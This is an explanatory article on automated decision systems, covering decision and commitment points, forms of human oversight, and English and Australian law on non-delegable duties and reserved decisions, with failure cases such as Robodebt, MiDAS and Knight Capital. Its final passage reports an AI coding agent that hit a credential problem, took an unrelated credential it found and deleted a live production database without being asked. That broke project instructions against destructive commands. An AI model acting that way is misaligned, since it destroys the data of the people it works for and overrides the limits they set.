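# Decisions that must stay with a person in automated systems, and how firms are held liable for them

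## Automated decisions, decision points and the parties involved

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide questions that a clerk, loan officer or doctor would otherwise decide, such as whether a family gets a benefit, whether an applicant gets a loan, or how much an insurer pays for a damaged roof. Banks, employers, hospitals and public bodies have long used simple forms of it. In newer forms, the software also carries out the decision by sending the letter or moving the money. An organisation that uses automated decision-making has to know which decisions a person must still make, and who is legally responsible when the software gets one wrong.

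An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or a transaction, or produces the output that determines it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, applies the term both to systems that use artificial intelligence and to systems that follow rules a programmer wrote in advance.

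### From a fixed rule to an agent

The simplest kind of automated decision follows a fixed rule. A health insurer might program its system to approve a standard blood test for any member whose premiums are up to date. Anyone can read the rule, and the same facts always give the same answer.

A decision based on a statistical score takes more steps. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that gives a learning algorithm the past transactions of customers who repaid their loans and of customers who did not. The algorithm produces a model that turns a new applicant's transactions into a probability of repayment. The bank then has to choose a cut-off, which depends on what it wants from its lending. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank earns $10 on each loan that is repaid and loses $90 on each one that goes bad. An applicant with repayment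 probability *p* is then worth 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*) dollars on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 0.9. A system with that cut-off refuses an applicant who scores 0.88, although that applicant would very probably repay.

An AI agent goes on to carry the decision out. In *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four UK regulators, describes agents as services that take in data, make decisions and carry out actions such as payments. They need not contain a large language model; software that follows rules can qualify. The DRCF sets out five levels of autonomy:

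- A tool does only what the user asks at that moment.
- An assistant plans a few steps and proposes the next one, but leaves the user to carry it out.
- An operator handles a bounded task from end to end once someone has authorised it, for instance by submitting an expense claim.
- A collaborator starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, and needs a person's approval for high-impact decisions.
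- An autonomous actor makes decisions and manages resources with little human help.

A decision-support system recommends an outcome and leaves the final decision to a person, so the EDPS treats it as partly automated. But if the person accepts the recommendation mainly because a machine produced it (a habit researchers call automation bias), the process is in effect automated. The definition above therefore includes output that settles a decision, regardless of who formally signs it.

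### Decision points

A process that looks like one decision from the outside is usually a series of decisions. A decision point is a step in a workflow where the software or a person chooses one of several outcomes.

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system in use in Australia, where the insurer uses seven AI agents to process small claims for food that spoiled in a power cut. A planner agent starts the workflow and a cyber agent handles data security. One agent checks that the policy covers the loss, another checks that severe weather matches the claim, a third looks for signs of fraud, and a fourth calculates the payout. An audit agent summarises the results for an employee, who makes the payment decision. Four of the agents have therefore made intermediate decisions about the claim before the employee sees it. Caetano and colleagues' definition of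 an automated decision system includes software that automates only such decisions.

An imaginary health insurer uses a system to approve or deny requests for treatment. In the United States this is called prior authorization. Before the patient receives a treatment, the insurer checks that the plan covers it and that it is medically necessary. Prior authorization typically applies to costly drugs, MRI scans and elective surgery, according to the *Prior Authorization White Paper* (2025) of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of US state insurance regulators. Claims review is a separate step after the treatment, when the insurer decides whether and how much to pay. In *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), the US health policy research organisation KFF cites a survey of 93 insurers in which 84% used AI or machine learning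 for tasks that include prior authorization.

The imaginary insurer's workflow has six decision points, in this order:

1. Intake. A doctor's office submits the request. The system accepts it as complete or asks for missing records, and marks it as standard or urgent.
2. Eligibility. The system checks whether the patient is a current member and whether the plan covers the treatment.
3. Medical necessity. The system compares the patient's condition and history with the insurer's clinical guidelines.
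4. Approval or denial. The system combines the earlier answers into an outcome.
5. Notice. The insurer tells the patient and the doctor, and chooses what reasons to give.
6. Appeal. If the patient or the doctor contests a denial, the insurer upholds or reverses it.

The second step, eligibility, is an administrative question that the insurer can normally answer from its own records, while the third, medical necessity, depends on the individual patient's clinical circumstances.

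The *Prior Authorization API* guidance from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency behind the main US public health programmes, lists three possible outcomes for the fourth step. An insurer under the CMS rule must approve the request and state when the approval ends, deny it with a specific reason, or ask for the information it still needs. For the fifth step, the same rule gives most of these insurers seven calendar days to give notice of a standard decision and 72 hours for an urgent one, as the law firm Manatt explains in *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*.

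A denial is an adverse decision, one that refuses, removes or reduces something a person has or has asked for. If the denial is wrong, the patient bears most of the harm. The NAIC paper mentions delayed care, abandoned treatment and emergency room visits. A wrong approval first costs the insurer money, then raises premiums for other members, who never hear of the case. It can also hurt the patient, when the treatment is unsafe or a needless scan exposes them to radiation. An insurer that tunes its system to make fewer errors of one kind will usually get more of the other, which shifts harm from one group to another.

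### The commitment point

A system often produces an answer some time before that answer takes effect. In decision analysis, which applies decision theory to practical choices, producing the answer is not enough to make a decision. *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (McNamee and Celona, 2008) defines a decision as a commitment of resources that one can revoke only at some cost. In its example, a company president who has settled on a bid of $500,000 but has not yet submitted it has not yet made a decision.

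*What is a decision?* (Powell, 2026) traces this view to the decision scientist Ronald Howard, who in 1966 called a decision "an irrevocable allocation of resources". Powell finds this definition too narrow because it seems to exclude every kind of planning. For example, a navigation app picks a route that may change with the traffic before anyone drives it. Both ideas are useful for automated workflows, under separate names. The decision point is where the choice is made. The commitment point is when the decision takes effect, after which the organisation can undo it only with effort or loss, if at all.

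At the health insurer, a "denied" entry in an internal file does not yet affect the patient, and an employee can change it in seconds. The commitment point is the notice. After a denial goes out, the patient may cancel an operation or go without a drug. An approval notice is a written promise to pay, and the hospital may go ahead once it is sent. If a reviewer catches an error before the notice goes out, correcting it takes only staff time. After that, somebody has to repair the consequences. If an agent decides and sends the notice in the same second, a reviewer has no time to step in unless the insurer builds in a pause.

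Some actions can be repaired more fully than others. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes by what recovery would take. The examples in the last column apply the paper's criteria to the insurer.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, since nothing outside has changed | Reading a member's policy record |
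| Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Changing "pending" to "denied" in an internal file |
| Compensable | A known further step, at a limited and knowable cost, to an acceptable equivalent | Paying a hospital twice, where the insurer can deduct the surplus from the next bill |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Cutting off a patient's access to a drug programme that only the pharmacy can reopen |
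| Irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Sending a patient's diagnosis to the wrong employer |

Restoring differs from compensating. An organisation can restore an earlier state only if it has a full record of that state and the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and if no outside party has seen the change or acted on it. A denial notice fails that last condition as soon as the patient reads it. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The insurer can reverse the denial, but it cannot undo the three weeks the patient went without treatment. The classes do not measure how bad a mistake is, and a compensable one can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

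### Where a person can come in

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In practice, this takes four forms, which differ mainly in where they occur relative to the commitment point.

Under prior approval, a system's output takes effect only after a reviewer has checked it and agreed. An organisation can require this for every case or only for some. The DRCF calls for clear thresholds at which an agent must seek a person's approval. Allianz uses such thresholds in handling insurance claims. According to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, software alone processed 49.7% of the company's German pet insurance claims in 2025. In Allianz's automated claims processing, cases go to human experts if the system is uncertain, and any potential rejection of an Australian food claim goes to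 an experienced claims handler.

When a reviewer has a power to stop, the system proceeds by default while the reviewer watches and can override one output or halt the whole process. If the reviewer does nothing, the case goes through, whereas under prior approval it would wait. The EDPS classes both forms as real-time oversight, which it considers the most consequential stage because the person can still prevent the harm.

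Organisations check a sample of decisions when there are too many for anyone to read them all. The check comes after the commitment point, so any errors the reviewer finds have already taken effect. A patient whose file falls outside the sample benefits only if the check leads the insurer to correct the system or reopen similar cases.

An appeal depends on the affected person noticing the error and contesting it. Patients can usually challenge a US health insurer's decision twice, first through an internal appeal to the insurer and then through an external review by a body independent of the plan. Appeals can correct wrong denials but rarely reveal wrong approvals, since a patient whose scan was approved has no reason to complain.

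### The parties and the law

The developer is the firm that builds or supplies the system, and the deployer is the firm or public body that uses it in its own work. European texts mostly call the developer the "provider". One company can be both developer and deployer, as when an insurer writes its own software. The reviewer is the person in the workflow who checks, approves or overrides the output. The EDPS calls this person the "operator" and expects them to have proper training and enough authority to overrule the system. The affected person is the one the decision concerns, here the patient.

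Four legal terms describe how these parties may have to pay for an error. A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce, and a developer and a deployer can use one to settle in advance which of them bears a loss. Negligence is causing harm by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom one owes a duty of care. Product liability makes the producer of a defective product, and sometimes its supplier, pay for the damage the defect causes. Many legal systems do not require proof of carelessness for this. A regulatory penalty is a fine or other sanction that a public authority imposes for breaking a rule, whether or not a victim sues.

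The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, backed by the Ministry of Justice, has issued a legal statement on how English law treats unintended harm caused by AI. It expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability, and negligence to provide the main framework where no contract does so, the law firm A&O Shearman reports in *AI liability*. A patient typically has a contract with the insurer but not with the firm that wrote the insurer's software.

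The software is not one of the parties. Caetano and colleagues point out that an organisation which "delegates" a decision to an algorithm has not delegated it in the legal sense, because an algorithm is not a legal subject and cannot receive the original decision-maker's authority. The DRCF likewise holds that an organisation using agents remains fully responsible for complying with the law, however autonomously they operate.

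## Two meanings of "non-delegable"

Lawyers use the word "non-delegable" for both duties and acts. A non-delegable duty is one whose holder stays liable even when someone else does the work. A hospital that owes its patients such a duty may have a contractor or software read their scans, but it is liable if careless work harms a patient. A non-delegable act is one that only a person, or a particular kind of person, may perform. If a statute gives a decision to a tax officer and a computer makes it instead, the decision may have no legal effect, even if it is accurate. A clearer name for such a decision is a "reserved decision".

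### A duty that its holder cannot shift

The leading English case on non-delegable duties is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). During a school swimming lesson in July 2000, a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties and suffered a serious brain injury. The council responsible for the school employed neither the swimming teacher nor the lifeguard, because an independent contractor had supplied both. An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence but not for an independent contractor's, so the girl argued that the council had breached a duty of its own.

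Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, asked whether that duty required the council to take care only in what it did through its own employees, or to make sure that whoever gave the lesson took care. Negligence law ordinarily imposes only the narrower duty, but he held that some relationships create the wider one. In those cases the defendant can usually delegate the work, but the duty remains its own. The defendant may also get the contractor to promise to cover any loss, but that promise does not affect the injured person's claim against the defendant.

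Leaving aside an older group of cases about dangerous works and hazards on the highway, Lord Sumption listed five features that mark out a non-delegable duty of care:

1. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant for protection. Prisoners and care home residents are other likely examples.
2. The claimant and the defendant already had a relationship before the negligent act. It placed the claimant in the defendant's custody or care, and a court can infer from it that the defendant took on a positive duty to protect the claimant.
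3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant performs that duty itself, through employees or through outsiders.
4. The defendant has handed a third party a function that is an integral part of the duty. The third party exercises the defendant's care of the claimant, and the control that goes with it, while performing that function.
5. The third party has been negligent in performing that very function, and not in some side matter.

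The court held that the council owed the girl a duty of this kind, and the case went back to the High Court to establish the facts.

Lord Sumption was anxious to keep such duties exceptional, and he approved several earlier rulings that had refused to find one. A school authority was not liable for a careless taxi firm that drove children to school, because its duty was only to arrange and pay for the transport. The Ministry of Defence was not liable for a hospital's negligent treatment of soldiers and their families, because the army had only arranged the treatment and had not undertaken to provide it. An English court would probably view a health insurer in the same way, since an insurer pays for treatment that somebody else gives. A bank does not have its loan applicants in its care. Most organisations that automate decisions about people therefore owe them no *Woodland* duty, although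 a contract or statute may impose a similar one. For instance, someone who contracts to do work carefully normally promises that whoever does the work will be careful.

### The hospital and the bought-in tool

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applied this reasoning to software in the final version of its legal statement on AI harms, published in July 2026. The law firm Mills & Reeve points out that the consultation draft had covered only vicarious liability, which software cannot trigger by itself because it is not a legal person. The barrister Anirudh Mandagere (2026) describes the Taskforce's new example in *You could be liable for not using AI*. An NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buys an AI diagnostic tool from a developer, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for the defect, because diagnosis is an integral part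 of the healthcare that the trust has taken responsibility for providing.

The example does not fit the fourth *Woodland* feature perfectly, because a software developer never has charge of the patient the way the swimming teacher had charge of the child. Lord Sumption also approved a ruling that a hospital was not liable for an outside laboratory's analysis of a tissue sample, but the hospital was not treating that patient. Where the hospital is treating the patient, the Taskforce's view seems better, because the patient depends on the hospital for the diagnosis and has no say in whether an employee, a contractor or a program produces it.

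The statement does not bind the courts, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it when they hear such claims (*AI and liability*, 2026).

### When the tool fails and nobody was careless

Suppose the trust's tool misses a tumour even though everyone took reasonable care. The developer tested it thoroughly and could not have predicted the failure. The trust checked that the tool was suitable and trained its staff, and the radiologist had good reason to rely on the result.

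The fifth *Woodland* feature is then missing, because no third party was negligent. The tool cannot be negligent, since only a person can owe or breach a duty of care. The developer could have been negligent, but did nothing wrong in this case. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce accepts that a negligence claim may not succeed if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict.

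A non-delegable duty of care is also not a guarantee of safety. *Woodland* relies on *Hughes v Percival*, an 1883 case in which a builder working on the defendant's house cut into a shared wall and brought down part of the house next door. Lord Blackburn held that the defendant had to see that the people doing the work used reasonable skill and care, but did not have to ensure that no damage would come to the neighbour's wall. On this reasoning, if everyone behind the diagnostic tool used reasonable skill and care, the trust has met its duty and the patient's claim fails.

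The Taskforce does not clearly settle the point. Mishcon de Reya reports the Taskforce's view that the holder of a non-delegable duty is likely to be liable for harm from AI even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI's use. A&O Shearman similarly reports that the trust could be liable even after taking all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. Both statements describe only the trust's own care. They could mean that the trust is liable whenever the tool fails, but they also fit *Woodland*, under which a trust that was not at fault can still be liable if its contractor was careless.

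Other parts of the statement favour this narrower reading. In the NHS example, the trust tries to blame a defect on the developer, and the Taskforce expects the trust to seek a contribution from the developer towards the damages. That remedy works only if the developer is also liable. *New tech, old law part 2*, by the solicitors Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), connects the passage to the five *Woodland* features, which include the third party's negligence. As A&O Shearman summarises the Taskforce's position, developers and users of AI will generally not be liable without fault to people with whom they have no contract. It would be odd for the Taskforce to create a large exception to that position without explaining it.

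The Taskforce's consultation drew questions about "liability gaps", including harm that results from a reasonable decision to use AI, according to a speaker on the statement reported in the Law Gazette. In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co expects a defendant in that position to argue that the claim fails because the clinician was not negligent. The patient would then have to seek compensation from the firms that developed or supplied the tool. Product liability may not help, because software sold on its own does not fit easily within the current British definition of a product.

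A court could close the gap by judging the output as if a person had produced it. If a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, the court could treat the missed tumour as a failure of care by the trust. Lord Sumption's reasoning supports this approach. He observed that schools' contractors now do work that employees used to do, and that the authorities would have been vicariously liable for those employees. A child should not lose protection because the school changed its staffing, and the same could be said of a patient whose hospital replaces a radiologist with software. However, *Woodland* still requires somebody to have been negligent, so the patient would probably lose under current law. The objection to dropping this requirement is that it would make hospitals insure their patients against unforeseeable faults.

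### An act that only a person may perform

Disputes over reserved decisions are about whether the decision exists in law. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows how much can depend on that question.

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1,157,000, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. A tax officer discussed the debt with both men, then entered some details into a computer template, which generated a letter. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. It offered to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, described as including interest, if Pintarich paid by 30 January 2015. This was about A$318,000 less than the full debt. Pintarich borrowed from a bank, which relied on the letter, and paid on the due date.

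The tax office later told Pintarich that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed the interest. In 2016 it agreed to waive only part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive interest when it sent the letter, and could not use that power again to waive less.

All three judges agreed with Pintarich that the letter's natural meaning was that the lump sum would clear both the tax and the interest. Two of them still ruled against him because, in their view, a decision to waive interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest. He had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the request. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair and might make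 it harder for people to rely on official letters, but they thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often.

Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that decisions usually involve a mental process but thought this description "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and a few statutes expressly treated a program's output as an agency's decision. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Here an officer with the necessary authority had dealt with a request assigned to him and sent a letter in response. Justice Kerr compared this to an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it unread. Everyone would accept that such an officer had made a decision. He also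 doubted that the problem would stay rare as human and automated decision-making became more entangled.

The dissent is more convincing about the consequences. A person who receives a letter cannot know what an official was thinking, yet under the majority's test an agency can disown the letter by giving evidence about its own employee's thoughts. But the majority's reasoning is limited, because the two judges were interpreting one power to waive interest and accepted that their general description of a decision might not suit every legal question. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal (Sladen Legal, *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*), so the ruling stood.

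### The British dispute over automated tax penalties

British tribunals had to decide whether a tax penalty is valid when a computer issues it. A company called Khan Properties filed a tax return about six weeks late, and HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, sent it a penalty notice in the name of a department. According to Ross Martin's *Computer not permitted to issue penalties*, the Taxes Management Act 1970 allowed an authorised officer to impose such a penalty at the amount that was "in his opinion" correct or appropriate. In 2017 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, ruled that this wording required a "flesh and blood human being who is an officer of HMRC". Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017) reports that the judge also thought the notice should name the officer, so that the taxpayer would know where to send an appeal.

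The next case, brought by Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw, concerned a different power, the power to require a tax return. HMRC had penalised both men for filing their personal returns late. A taxpayer has to file a return only after receiving a notice to do so, and the 1970 Act provides for "an officer of the Board", meaning an HMRC officer, to give that notice. In 2018 the First-tier Tribunal itself asked who had given the notices, without inviting submissions on the question, and cancelled the penalties because HMRC could not identify an officer.

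HMRC appealed. According to the legal news service Out-Law, it explained that it issued the notices by having a team of officers set the criteria for who had to file, then using computers to search its database for taxpayers who met them. The Upper Tribunal accepted this in *Commissioners for HM Revenue and Customs v Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw* (2019). An officer had to have authorised the notice, but HMRC did not have to name the officer. A person could therefore satisfy the statute by approving a rule in advance and leaving a computer to apply it. This requirement is much looser than the one in *Pintarich*, where the officer had to reach a conclusion about the particular request.

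Parliament then changed the law through section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, which lets HMRC as a body do anything that tax legislation allows an officer to do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". The section lists both notices to file and penalty decisions of the kind at issue in Khan Properties. It also applies retrospectively, except where a court or tribunal had ruled against HMRC before 11 March 2020 and its order still stood.

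Section 103 defeated Peter Marano's challenge to penalties that included one of £574,422. HMRC had produced little more than computer records of what it had sent him. The Upper Tribunal found no proof that an officer had authorised any of it and said that Marano would have won under the earlier law. The Court of Appeal upheld the tribunal's decision against him in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), so HMRC now has to prove only that a notice came from HMRC. Lady Justice Asplin added that section 103 "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". The parties agreed that HMRC's computers did not make decisions, and the court left open whether the section would permit a process with no human involvement.

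Together with *Pintarich*, these cases show that reserving a decision for an officer does not always protect the person it affects. Khan Properties escaped a penalty because no officer had made the decision, but Pintarich lost a waiver for the same reason.

### How the two ideas combine

Whether an organisation owes a non-delegable duty is a separate question from whether a person must perform a particular act, so all four combinations are possible. The examples in the table come from the United Kingdom.

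| | A person must perform the act | Software may perform the act |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation owes a non-delegable duty of care | A hospital brings in an agency doctor to prescribe a prescription-only drug to a patient on a ward. Only an authorised practitioner may prescribe it, and the hospital is liable if the doctor is careless. | A hospital uses software to read a scan, where no rule requires a person to read it. The hospital is still liable to the patient if the developer's carelessness caused a wrong reading. |
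| The organisation owes no such duty | HMRC imposes a late-filing penalty under the 1970 Act, as the tribunal interpreted it in Khan Properties. An officer must decide on it, but the company is not in HMRC's care. | HMRC imposes the same penalty since the 2020 Act. It may use a computer and need not prove that an officer took part. |

In the bottom row, Parliament moved a decision from one column to the other without giving HMRC a new duty of care. HMRC still has to defend the penalty if the company appeals.

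An organisation that confuses the two ideas can make expensive mistakes. A hospital might have a doctor approve every output of its diagnostic tool and assume that the doctor or the developer now carries the liability, but the hospital still owes its duty to the patient. A tax authority might accept full responsibility for its software's errors and offer to compensate anyone affected. If the statute reserves the decision to an officer, people can still challenge the penalties issued through the software, even those it calculated correctly. A breach of a non-delegable duty usually leads to a claim for damages, whereas a decision made in breach of a reservation is usually set aside or treated as never made.

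### When a firm reserves a decision by its own policy

A firm can also choose to reserve certain decisions for a person, as Allianz does for rejections of Australian food claims. Such a policy has much less legal force than a statute, and the firm can usually change it whenever it likes. If the software rejected a claim without involving a claims handler, the policy alone would not make the rejection void. The customer would need to show that the insurer had broken the insurance contract or the law.

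In *Pintarich*, an internal limit had no effect on legal authority. The tax officer believed that a more senior colleague had to approve any waiver above A$75,000, but both sides accepted that he had the legal power to waive the whole amount. His belief still mattered because it helped to explain why he had reached no conclusion about the interest.

An internal policy can still count against the firm that wrote it. If the firm promises human review in its contracts, a customer who does not get it may sue for breach. In a negligence claim, the policy may be evidence that the firm knew the risk and had a practical way to reduce it. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce considers a professional who fails to oversee an AI system's outputs likely to be negligent. A firm that ignored its own review rule would find that criticism harder to answer. The court would still ask what reasonable care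 required, so a firm is not negligent merely because it fell short of its own unusually strict rule. Public bodies have less freedom, because English courts can hold them to a published policy unless they have a good reason to depart from it.

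## Which decisions do the most harm when automation fails

The harm from a wrong automated decision depends on six things. Severity is how badly the decision hurts one person. Reversibility is how much of that harm anyone can undo. Reach is the number of people the same error affects. Speed is how quickly a decision passes its commitment point, which determines how long anyone has to stop it. Concealment is how long the error continues before someone with the power to stop it finds out. Contestability is whether the affected person can challenge the decision in time for the challenge to help.

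A fault affects more people the longer it lasts. For example, if a system makes 2,000 decisions a day, a fault that spoils 5% of them would affect 100 people if staff caught it on the first day and 36,500 if it lasted a year. Human officials make mistakes too, but their mistakes vary, and an official can notice that a case looks odd. Caetano and colleagues point out that this everyday discretion disappears when software deals with customers directly.

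A rough three-point scale, on which 3 is always the worst, makes it easier to compare different kinds of decision.

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A loss the person can absorb | Serious loss of money, work or housing | Death, injury or detention |
| Reversibility | Staff can restore or fully compensate the loss | Recovery needs outside help or open-ended effort | Nobody can recover the loss |
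| Reach | Fewer than 1,000 people | 1,000 to 100,000 people | More than 100,000 people |
| Speed | Takes effect over weeks | Takes effect within hours or days | Takes effect within seconds or minutes |
| Concealment | Comes to light within days | Comes to light within months | Lasts for years, or never comes to light |
| Contestability | The person can get a hearing before the decision takes effect | The person can contest it only afterwards, or with difficulty | The person has no realistic way to contest it |

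### False debts and false accusations

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Justice Beach describes how it worked in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the fortnightly figure with the income the person had reported while on benefits. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who did not supply enough information owed a debt, which the government could take out of later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

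This calculation works only for people with a steady income. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reported earning nothing in her 13 fortnights on benefits, but the averaged figures make it look as if she hid A$13,000.

The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated only by averaging. It had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, an average of roughly A$1,970 each.

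Before Robodebt, officials used averaging only "relatively seldom" and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to the Royal Commission findings quoted in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The law blog barnoldlaw (2023) explains that the department used to select about 20,000 files a year with large mismatches, and an officer checked each one. Robodebt was meant to cover more than 850,000 possible overpayments identified between 2010 and 2013. Many people would have needed payslips several years old to disprove a debt.

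In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. The tribunal that heard benefit appeals then rejected averaging in numerous cases, so a person who appealed could win, but the government kept using the same calculation against everyone else. In Justice Beach's view, it had certainly become clear by 2017, more than two years before the scheme ended, that the calculation was unlawful.

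The first robodebt class action settlement, in 2021, was worth about A$112 million. A Royal Commission later released thousands of documents, which supported a new claim that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. People whose money the government wrongly recovered can generally choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or try to prove larger losses. Justice Beach noted many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts, and the settlement also covers people close to someone who died, if the death caused them a recognised psychiatric illness. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of individually assessed payments, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

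The 2015 budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. SBS News puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake, but its software, MiDAS, accused people of fraud as well as overpayment. Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS identified suspected fraud and assessed penalties. The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an early review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state's later, much larger review separates the cases that involved staff from those that did not.

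Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which people received a fraud penalty and did not appeal. The computer had resolved 40,195 of them by itself, and the state reversed 85% of those fraud findings. The computer had started the other 22,589 cases and then passed them to an investigator, and the state reversed 44% of those. The two rates imply about 44,000 reversed findings.

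The agency may have sent investigators different kinds of case, so the difference between 85% and 44% does not prove that they halved the error rate. Even 44% is a very high error rate for fraud accusations, partly because staff and software used the same bad method. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covered 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that the person had worked while claiming benefits. This is essentially the Robodebt calculation, and the US Department of Labor later disallowed it.

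A claimant could still owe money after a reversal. The state's final review found that most of the reversals concerned people who had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The errors in their cases were the fraud accusation and the resulting penalty.

Few people contested the findings. Appeals resolved only 4,955 cases from the period, about 7% of the total. One reason, according to a lawsuit reported by the Associated Press (2017), was that the system sent its questions to online accounts that claimants never looked at, so they could not reply. Those who did appeal exposed the problem early. The magazine Government Technology quotes a judge who dismissed a fraud allegation in July 2014 because MiDAS could not read information collected for the case. The agency let the computer keep deciding fraud cases for another year. It eventually set out to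 refund more than $20.8 million.

The Dutch childcare benefit scandal is harder to attribute to software. The tax authority used a risk-scoring model to help choose which claims to examine, but officials enforced the repayment demands under very strict rules. The size of the later compensation therefore reflects the failure of the whole process and does not measure the harm the model caused.

One label in that process could do serious harm even when the debt was real. If the authority recorded that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, the parent could not repay in instalments. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a finance minister's letter to the lower house of the Dutch parliament, describes parents who in principle owed the money but had wrongly received this label. Checking only the amount would not have revealed the error.

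By the end of 2025, the Dutch compensation body had assessed more than 69,000 applications. Each parent it recognised as a victim received at least €30,000, and the average was €40,400. The total was more than €1.7 billion, according to the Dutch upper house (Eerste Kamer, 2026). About 9,000 parents were still waiting for a separate commission to assess their additional losses. The commission can handle about 900 people a year, so clearing the queue would take about ten years. The government is now offering those parents faster standard payments and wants to finish compensating all parents by the end of 2027.

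### Failures that outrun the people watching

Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission explains the cause in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's software took customers' orders, broke them into smaller ones and sent those to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

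In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the setting activated Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept trading.

Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Its eventual loss was about $10 million for every minute of faulty trading. The loss brought Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The trades also moved prices, so other investors gained or lost money. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%.

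Knight's staff had two chances to notice the problem. Starting about an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails before the open that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could stop the orders, and staff could not quickly work out where the position was coming from.

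The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 was faster still, taking nine seconds. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave the first detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It searched for another credential, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked for the deletion, and the volume held the live database.

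Crane had created the credential to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletion. His project's instructions barred the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked for them, but they were only text for the model to follow, and Railway's system did not enforce them.

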